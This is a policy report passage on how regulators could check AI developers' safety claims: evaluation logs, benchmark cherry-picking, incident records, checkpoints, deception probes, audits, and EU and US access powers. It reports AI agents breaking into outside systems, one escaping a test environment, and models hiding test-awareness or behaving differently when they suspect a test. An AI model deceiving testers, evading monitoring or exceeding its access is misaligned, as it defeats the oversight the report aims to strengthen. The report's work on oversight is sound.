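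Outside researchers often can't see the evidence. In *SayDo*, OpenAI's GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely for any firm conclusion, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 returned only summaries, which showed no sign that it suspected a test. A regulator could ask the companies for the full reasoning. Even the full reasoning would show only the minimum number of cases in which a model suspected a test, because a model may suspect one without writing so, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. The paper cites an Anthropic experiment, impossible with logs alone, that adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal workings to suppress its awareness of being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some staged temptations.

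If a company reported that its model recognises 5% of tests, the regulator would need the transcripts and the wording of the question put to the model as well as the percentage, because the result depends heavily on the method. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well models can tell test transcripts from ordinary use. It found that the models' ranking could change depending on which model had produced the ordinary transcripts, and that a question that worked well for one model could leave another close to guessing.

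### The best of 27 variants

A company can mislead with accurate scores by running many tests and publishing only the best result. Suppose it has 27 variants of a model, each with a true leaderboard rating of 1,300, and chance gives measured ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company tests one variant, its measured rating will average 1,300. If it tests all 27 and publishes the best, the published rating will average about 1,320, because the highest of 27 independent, normally distributed results lies on average about two standard deviations above the mean. Most of this gain comes from the first ten variants. The best of two would average about 1,306, and the best of ten about 1,315.

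The winning variant's log would show nothing wrong. To detect the problem, a regulator needs a list of every variant the company tested, or a fresh test of the winner, whose rating should fall back to about 1,300. With dangerous abilities, a company could mislead by reporting its lowest score instead. Reporting the lowest of 27 hacking scores would understate the risk by about two standard deviations.

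Meta, the owner of Facebook, faced a dispute over this in April 2025. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the models' ratings. In its launch announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, Meta credited "an experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model with a rating of 1417. The version that anyone could download was a different one. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Chatbot Arena did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". But Meta did not say that the rating didn't apply to the downloadable version.

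The site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the downloadable version. AiNews reports that several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then outperformed the downloadable version.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, said a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions was "simply not true". He blamed uneven quality on early technical problems at the services running the models (ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*). In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that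 the team had used different models for different tests (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). His departure to start a company may have influenced his remarks, but they fit what the site had already found about the Arena entry.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 of the site's comparisons and identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested there shortly before the launch, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own complaints about the site.

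The two sides disagree about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report it inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

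LMArena's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 10. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation was about 10 points and the best of 27 would gain about 20. The gap between the copies was ordinary noise, as LMArena says, but four other models ranked between them, so noise of that size can change a model's place on the leaderboard.

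Luck therefore probably explains little of Llama 4's high rating. Meta had publicised the rating of one model while releasing another, and a list of its submissions with a hash for each would have shown this immediately. Testing many variants is reasonable if the company releases the winner, and LMArena argues that it helps companies find their best model. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every result, including those of private variants. That rule would be more useful to a regulator because it would also cover variants a company never releases.

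### Following an incident from alert to closure

Another invented case shows what an incident record can add. At 2:10 one morning a monitoring program flags an AI agent trying passwords on another organisation's server. At nine an analyst reviews the alert (triage) and rates it severity 2 on a scale where 1 is worst. At noon a manager changes the rating to 4 and writes "probably test traffic". Two days later someone closes the ticket with the note "no customer impact". Six weeks later the other organisation complains.

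The first alert would disprove any claim by the company that it had no reason to suspect a break-in before the complaint. The severity change shows who decided the incident was unimportant, and when. The closing note shows that staff considered only their own customers and fixed nothing.

Severity ratings matter most when they determine what a company must report. If the threshold were severity 2, the company would not have had to report this incident after the manager's change. A regulator could ask for every incident that staff had downgraded below the threshold, and look first at changes made just before a reporting deadline. Most downgrades will have good reasons, since careful analysts err on the high side when they first rate an unclear alert.

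As with unreported crashes, random sampling is poor at finding rare cases. Suppose a company had 20,000 alerts in a year and closed 19,700 without opening a ticket. If the regulator reads 150 of those at random and finds nothing serious, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the 19,700 were serious, but that could still be almost 400 alerts. It would do better to concentrate on suspicious groups, such as alerts closed within a minute or closed by the team responsible for the model.

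No incident record can prove that there were no other incidents, because it covers only what monitors or people noticed. The underlying activity logs could fill some of the gaps, if they still exist. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* includes a made-up audit finding in which a company had deleted the relevant conversations under its normal schedule before anyone investigated. The suggested remedy is to keep flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days, but that wouldn't save a session that nobody flagged. OpenAI says it took about eight weeks to discover its agent's access to the Australian Medicare portal, which was possible only because it still had records of the activity. A company that deleted unflagged logs after 30 days could honestly report that it had found nothing.

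### What a checkpoint adds

If the company has kept the tested checkpoint, a regulator can compare its hash with the released file's hash to see whether the two files are identical. This is harder when customers use the model over the internet and never receive the file. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers change the model offered under a given name without notice, and that intermediaries may serve compressed copies by default. Brundage and colleagues propose comparing statistical patterns in the answers of the audited model and the public one. A regulator could do this without the file, but the result would be a probability rather than the definite answer a hash gives.

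Any compression of a model changes its hash, so two different hashes don't prove that a company swapped in a more dangerous model. A product's filters, tools and standing instructions can also change while the model's hash stays the same, so the regulator needs a record of those too.

Access to the checkpoint also allows tests that can't be done by questioning the finished product, such as fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on selected examples. If a model doesn't explain how to make a poison, it may lack the information, or it may have been trained to withhold it. If an auditor fine-tunes a copy on examples that don't contain the answer, and the copy then gives it, the original probably contained the information already. This matters because a thief could fine-tune the model the same way, and so could anyone if the company publishes the parameters. Brundage and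 colleagues also want auditors to test versions without safeguards, to see how much harm could result if the safeguards failed.

Auditors can also examine the model's internals. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a model as it works to predict something about its answer, such as whether it is deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at those rates, a probe would produce many false alarms if deception were rare. Among 100,000 answers of which 100 were deceptive, it would catch at least 95 but also flag about 1,000 honest answers. A flag would therefore justify little more than a closer look. Researchers also trained the probes on staged deception, and a model might deceive in other ways.

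Earlier checkpoints show how a model changed. If the model refused to help with weapons only after safety training, that supports the company's claim that the training worked. If a dangerous ability was already present in a checkpoint from March, the regulator can ask why the company didn't report it until July. The regulator can make these comparisons only if the company kept the checkpoints and either ran the same test on each or lets someone else run it.

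### Four levels of assurance

The four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose are the most detailed plan for combining these records.

| Level | Length | What auditors would have | What they could still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The ability to query several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | Already |
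| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, past incidents, decision records, interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models including their parameters, training data, safety-related internal messages | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
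| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates were based on the assumption that heavy investment would start soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every leading developer, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors don't read a company's own test logs and incident history until level 2, so at level 1 they would probably miss both the 27 variants and the downgraded ticket.

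The timing of each check would depend on how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as who may approve a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the public product continuously. Each finding would come with conditions and expire when those conditions no longer held. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst about whatever they couldn't see, as financial auditors can. That rule gives the company a reason to grant access without anyone going to court, but only if customers, insurers or regulators care about the result.

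### A test for each record

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* is about auditors who work for the company and report to its board. A regulator could still use the paper's list of records, because it pairs each record with something to check.

| Record | Check |
|---|---|
| Unredacted reports of attacks by the company's own testers | Did the company fix the underlying weakness, or only block the particular prompts that worked? |
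| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Did the testers try hard enough to bring the ability out? |
| Checkpoints | Is the released version the one that passed the safety tests? |
| History of changes to the training code | Are any changes unauthorised or undocumented? |
| Logs of use and security events | What happened in attacks that the company detected and blocked? |
| Incident reports | Did each incident lead to a change in the model, its safeguards or company policy? |
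| Board and risk committee minutes | Did a release go ahead despite an unresolved safety objection? |

Several of these checks need two records. For example, a company may promise a new filter in an incident report, but a regulator can confirm that the filter exists only by checking the history of code changes or testing the product.

Internal auditors could start sooner than outsiders, since they already work within the company's security controls. But the company pays them, and according to the paper, outsiders may see this as the company checking its own work. A regulator could reduce the problem by repeating a few of the auditors' checks each year.

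### Can tests show that something is absent?

Governments increasingly want assurance that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu argue that more test logs can't provide it, since a model with such an objective may behave during testing as if it had none. They call a safety claim "fragile" if independent checkers can't reproduce the evidence, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. They accept that ordinary testing is often good enough for narrower claims, such as how biased a model is or whether it has a particular ability.

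They propose a voluntary trial in which a company makes a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The company would back this with three pieces of evidence:

- a probe that recognises from the model's internals when a request is of that kind;
- an experiment that switches off parts of the model to find those on which the refusals depend;
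- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training and not before.

An independent checker would reproduce all three inside a secure enclave, which would take one advanced AI chip about a day. The checker or another outside body would set minimum standards in advance, and the company could not negotiate them down. The checker would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed.

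The fixed standards and guaranteed publication would prevent a company from showing only its successes. But the trial doesn't quite address the problem that motivates it. It can only cover claims that the checker can decide with a set of test questions, and "this model has no hidden objectives" isn't one of them. A successful trial would provide much stronger evidence for the claim about refusals, but no new evidence for the claim about objectives.

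Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that companies might train models to produce neat evidence that has little to do with how the models behave. They think three separate kinds of evidence would be harder to fake than one. They expect that current enclaves could handle some of the work for models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set of experiments for models above about 400 billion. Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, already has 400 billion. If the methods don't work at that size, they advise governments to demand narrower claims, which seems sensible whatever the trial finds.

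### Protecting the model from theft

Companies have good reason to worry about letting outsiders near a checkpoint, because whoever steals its parameters can run the model without the company's filters. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two leading developers. Evaluation logs and incident records carry much less of this risk, since a regulator can read them without access to the parameters. They can still be dangerous, because a log of successful hacking exercises may contain working attacks.

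The simplest protection is to have auditors read the records on the company's premises. The internal-audit paper describes a clean room where auditors work on a computer with no external network connection. They can't copy text, attach a drive or take screenshots, and the company logs everything they open. Only technical specialists would use the room, while general auditors would read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems. Lawyers and accountants already use similar rooms when one company considers buying another. Outsiders have also read an AI company's records on its premises at least once, under tight limits, when the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in worked at OpenAI's offices.

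Limits on time and quantity can protect a company too. OpenAI let Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, read the normally hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for a fixed period and at a restricted rate. The trial is more persuasive than a laboratory demonstration because it involved two of OpenAI's main models at the time. The rate limit makes it hard to copy the models' abilities, but it also limits how many cases the auditor can examine.

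Secure enclaves are further from everyday use. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested one with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trial used only small systems not in commercial service. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype also used a small model and ran it slowly. For now, a regulator wanting to examine a leading model's internals would probably have to send people to the company.

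### Protecting users' privacy

Privacy is mainly a problem for incident records. Evaluation logs contain mostly invented tasks, but an incident file may include a real person's conversation about an illness or a crime. Keeping such conversations longer helps investigators but increases the harm if they leak.

A company could search its conversations for the regulator instead of handing them over. The regulator would write a question, such as how many high-severity alerts staff closed within an hour, watch an employee run the search, and take away only the count. It could then pick a few cases at random and read them on site, with names removed.

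The regulator would have to control the exact terms of the search. Tesla's two searches for Smart Summon damage reports gave very different counts, and a supervisor who doesn't know what the fields mean could watch either search without noticing anything wrong. None of the three proposals reports a trial of supervised searching. The nearest precedent is METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, but there Anthropic itself supplied the answers to a structured list of questions.

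### Too much to read, and too few people to read it

Evaluation logs can be so long that nobody would read them in full. Kapoor and colleagues ran AI agents through 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service, which cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 125,000 hours to read them all, or more than 60 years of full-time work. The true figure is lower, because agents tend to resend earlier text at each step and a reader could skip the repeats.

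Kapoor and colleagues had an AI model read the logs from four of their nine tests. It found that some agents had searched for the answers online and others had charged flights to the wrong credit card. It also found that one agent program had been leaking test data to the model being tested, and the researchers threw out that program's results. This is good evidence that automated reading finds problems people would miss, though not that it finds them all. For rare and dangerous acts, Kirgis and colleagues advise setting the search to miss as little as possible and having people check what it flags. A regulator would also be wise not to rely on the audited company's own model to read the logs.

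Sampling keeps the amount people have to read manageable. The average attempt in that project produced about 115,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, so reading 100 of them in full would take one person up to 14 weeks. A regulator could spend that time on a mix of random attempts and ones the software had flagged. The random ones would show how much the software was missing.

Few people can judge whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability, and that shortage is hard to overcome. An illustrative plan in the internal-audit paper allots 100 days to auditing one company's tests for dangerous hacking ability and 80 to auditing its incident response. According to the paper, ordinary computer-security auditors could probably do much of the work on incident response, logging and access controls, because those systems resemble the ones they already check. A new regulator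 could therefore start with incident records, hire most of its staff from existing professions, and reserve its few AI specialists for the evaluation logs and checkpoints of the most capable models.

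## What can governments already require AI developers to hand over?

The European Union (EU) can already demand most of these records from companies that make large AI models, and it sent its first formal requests in August 2026. California requires summaries and incident reports, but its AI law gives officials no special right to see the logs behind them. The US federal government and the United Kingdom test some models before release, mainly by agreement with the developers. The table sorts the main powers, as of early December 2026, by the six degrees of access.

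| Degree of access | European Union | California and New York | US federal government | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | A public summary of each model's training data | A published safety framework and a report on each new model (New York from January 2027) | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI |
| Structured report | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Critical safety incidents (New York from January 2027) | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI |
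| Documents on request | Yes, in use since August 2026 | Through the attorney general's general power to investigate | Through the general powers of the consumer protection agency | Nothing specific to AI |
| Raw records on request | For models, whatever the EU needs to check compliance; for high-risk products, data sets and logs from December 2027 | As above | As above | Nothing specific to AI |
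| Standing access or presence on site | Inspections of offices in the EU, for some AI products; no permanent inspectors | No | No | No |
| The regulator's own measurement | Yes, with no public sign of use so far | No | By agreement | By agreement |

### Europe's powers over models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, separately from the products built on them. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

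Two articles let the European Commission, the EU's executive, check whether developers do this. The first, *Article 91*, lets the Commission request the documents that the Act already requires a developer to write, and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That phrase doesn't mention logs, but it is probably broad enough to cover evaluation logs and incident records if the Commission can explain why it needs them. A developer that sends an incomplete, incorrect or misleading answer risks a fine, even if its lawyers wrote the answer.

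The second power is to test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. The Commission may ask for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model questions, or through other means, "including source code".

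The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for these tests. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules go much further than the AI Act's own wording. The Commission can ask for the model's parameters, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, which would be enough to run probes on the model's internals. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

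The Commission can make a developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, but only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This stops the developer from learning the test questions and preparing a model for them. However, if someone stole the parameters during an evaluation, the developer might have no record of how it happened. A log kept by a third party would probably satisfy both the Commission and the developer.

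Outside experts can do the testing for the Commission. The Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer, or any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert isn't independent, but the Commission decides.

These powers have been in force since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. But neither article lets officials search a developer's office.

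### The first requests

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests, which were questions, on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports more than 30 recipients.

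Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether developers had to answer. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, uses the same term in its rules for AI products. Under those rules, a company may decline a simple request but risks a fine if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. Article 91 makes no exception for simple requests and provides that developers "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, so a developer that ignored the August letter would have been taking a considerable risk.

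The office also asked about the summer's break-ins. OpenAI had already sent it documents about the agent that broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had done the same for a model that gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office found these voluntary disclosures insufficient and made formal requests.

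*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As reported, it mostly asked for the companies' own accounts, so the incident records and activity logs would be the natural next request.

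Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers. Formal investigations could open the same month.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment. The exemption should help OpenAI much less if the underlying model was already on sale in the EU. The argument for exemption is stronger for a model that a company has only used internally, and the Commission might have to wait until that model is released before it could demand the records.

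The Commission also depends on hearing about an incident in the first place. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints from companies that build on the models.

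The EU has few people to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If it assigned six people to each evaluation, it could run only six at once, and nobody would be left to read the replies from more than 30 developers. The Omnibus provides for the AI Office to have "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget process.

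Several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the office to do more than question developers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they point out that the most demanding duties fall on developers that declare themselves covered. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their computing power and test results. The law already allows much of this verification, so they are mainly asking for money and staff.

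### High-risk products and the 2027 delay

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" products, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These rules come closest to a legal duty to keep raw records. Article 12 requires the product to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the organisation using the product to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A job applicant rejected in January who complained in August might therefore find that the employer had already deleted the log.

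Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, national authorities get full access to the documentation of these products and to the data sets used to train and test them. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the product meets the rules and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. Testing the data before reading the code makes sense for most of these products, since bias in a hiring program, for example, is usually easier to detect from its decisions than from its code.

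Almost none of this works in practice yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus moved the duties for most stand-alone high-risk products from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the logging rules and the definition of a high-risk product, but not Article 74, which gives national authorities a right of access to high-risk products. They therefore have this right before any product legally counts as high-risk.

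The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready. Many governments weren't ready either. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for enforcement, which was due in August 2025. The delay also means that more products will be on the market before the rules start, and those products are exempt from most of the rules until their design changes significantly. Developers and users of products intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

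The Omnibus did add one strong power. The European Commission's *Article 75* puts the AI Office in sole charge of most AI products whose developer also made the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. For these products, the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets the office:

- enter the company's premises in the EU;
- examine and copy records on any medium;
- question staff and record their answers;
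- seal rooms and files during an inspection;
- order the company to keep any data needed to assess compliance.

Where national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the office must ask for it, but the judge may not demand to see the office's case file. A company that resists faces a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. For a company with yearly turnover of $20 billion, that is up to about $2.7 million a day.

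The order to keep data is especially useful because a company might otherwise delete the evidence on its normal schedule. But until December 2027, the office can use these powers mainly to enforce the Act's bans on certain uses of AI and its rules on labelling AI-generated content. As the texts read, it could search a company's Dublin office over unlabelled fake videos, but not over missing safety tests on a model that might help people build weapons. For the tests, it would have to use Articles 91 and 92. Even for products, the office can enter premises only in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco.

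### How soon must a company report an incident?

The EU, California and New York have each set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk (Article 55) | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office | Yes |
| EU, high-risk products (Article 73) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A national authority, or the AI Office for products under its sole charge | Only once the high-risk rules start |
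| California (SB 53) | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority | Since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |

OpenAI says it told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in nearly four weeks after discovering it. It would have had about two weeks under California's deadline and three days under New York's.

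California's SB 53 probably did not cover the break-in, though. The law counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: someone is hurt because a person stole or tampered with a model's parameters, someone is hurt because the developer lost control of a model, or a catastrophic risk has led to harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that reads files on a government server without hurting anyone would meet the definition of a critical safety incident only if it had also deceived OpenAI in this way and shown a materially higher risk of harm on that scale.

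California's threshold is much higher than NHTSA's for robotaxis, which covers even a scraped bumper if the damage exceeds $1,000. The burden of reporting is a weak justification for the difference, since only a handful of companies train models of this size. A better argument for California's definition is that nobody yet agrees on what a minor AI incident is, although regulators would learn which minor incidents matter from reports of near misses.

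A California report is also brief. It gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company writes the description itself, as with the narrative in a crash report, and does not have to include any logs.

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a developer must investigate a serious incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the product in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This could mean keeping the exact checkpoint, instructions and filters that were in use at the time. The American state laws seem to have no equivalent rule.

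Many other countries have even less. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What California and New York can demand

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it requires the most of those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

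They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. This is unusual because it covers the period before release, which European law may miss. The public can't obtain these summaries or the incident reports under California's public records law, but the office will publish an anonymized annual overview.

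A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This rule doesn't cover the evaluation logs that a report was based on, so a company could delete them a month after publication without breaking it.

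The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that honestly didn't know its test had failed would therefore not be breaking this rule if its ignorance was reasonable. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the EU, a company with sales of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million.

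SB 53 gives officials no power to inspect AI developers. If they doubted a report, they would have to rely on the attorney general, who can investigate suspected violations of state law and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testimony. Subpoenas could cover logs and internal messages, but they are poorly suited to checking a random sample of reports that look fine, because they are meant for investigating suspected violations.

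The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. State officials could also have read the company's safety plan with almost no redactions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with wording close to that of California's law, and seem to have removed the duty to keep such detailed test records.

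The rule on test records that New York dropped was probably the most useful clause in either New York's or California's law for checking a company's account. It would have added little work for developers, who need such records for their own work. Companies had a reasonable case for matching California, because slightly different rules in two states would double the paperwork. But New York could have copied California's forms and kept its rule on test records.

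The amended act has some advantages over SB 53. Its reporting deadline is shorter, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. It also creates an office within the state's bank and insurance regulator, which has long experience of examining companies' books and can write further rules. Those rules might eventually restore what the legislature took out.

### Washington's voluntary access

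No US federal law requires AI developers to give the government their safety test results. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report these results and how they protected their models' parameters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The government can still use powers that don't mention AI. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for harm to children. The agency used section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it demand special reports from companies without first accusing them of anything. It could use a similar order to ask about hacking tests, although it has few specialists in the subject.

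Since 2024, leading developers have let a Commerce Department centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before release under voluntary agreements. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that an executive order in early June 2026 built on this by calling for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, while disclaiming any licensing requirement.

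Even where no statute mentions test logs, a developer may find it difficult to refuse a request for them from a government that can halt sales of its product. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system.

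The public doesn't know whether the government has asked for logs. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that officials would not disclose details of the AI testing framework. Secrecy is reasonable for the test questions and any dangerous abilities the tests uncover, but it is harder to defend for the terms of testing, such as whether testers can see a model's reasoning or how long the government keeps the results. Without knowing those terms, the public can't tell whether a government test was an independent check or a demonstration by the company.

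### Who could stop a release?

Several proposals in Congress would make access compulsory, but none is law. The most intrusive is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the code, training data, parameters and details of the training. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

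The senators want Congress to have its own evidence about whether these models could escape human control or help an enemy. The Department of Energy is a sensible choice, since it already runs nuclear weapons laboratories with secure computers. But a government store of every leading model's parameters would be a very valuable target for spies. The EU's rules seem more secure, because access under them should suit the purpose of each evaluation, and evaluators could often work on the developer's computers.

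OpenAI published a less strict plan on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) reviewed it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it couldn't block them, and a developer could go ahead with the release if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would publish reports on their safety tests, hire an independent auditor every year, and remain liable for severe harm. A federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

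OpenAI argues that no single company should decide how fast AI develops. It also points out that only the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers to use in the tests. Khan replies that this is an argument for the government to run the tests itself, whereas OpenAI wants companies to help design the methods. She suggests that with only about five leading developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

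The deadline could also undermine CAISI's access to documents, because a developer gains by answering slowly if the review period keeps running while CAISI waits. Tesla needed six extra weeks to find its crash records, and a delay that long could use up most of a pre-release review. A simple remedy would be to start the review period only when the developer has delivered everything CAISI asked for.

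Khan finds a similar weakness in the reports, which the developer would write and redact itself. The annual auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework. She proposes that developers also file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator, who could check that the public one is complete. She also warns against cancelling state laws before the federal tests exist. SB 53 is already in force, but there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control, so the country could go for years with neither state laws nor federal tests.

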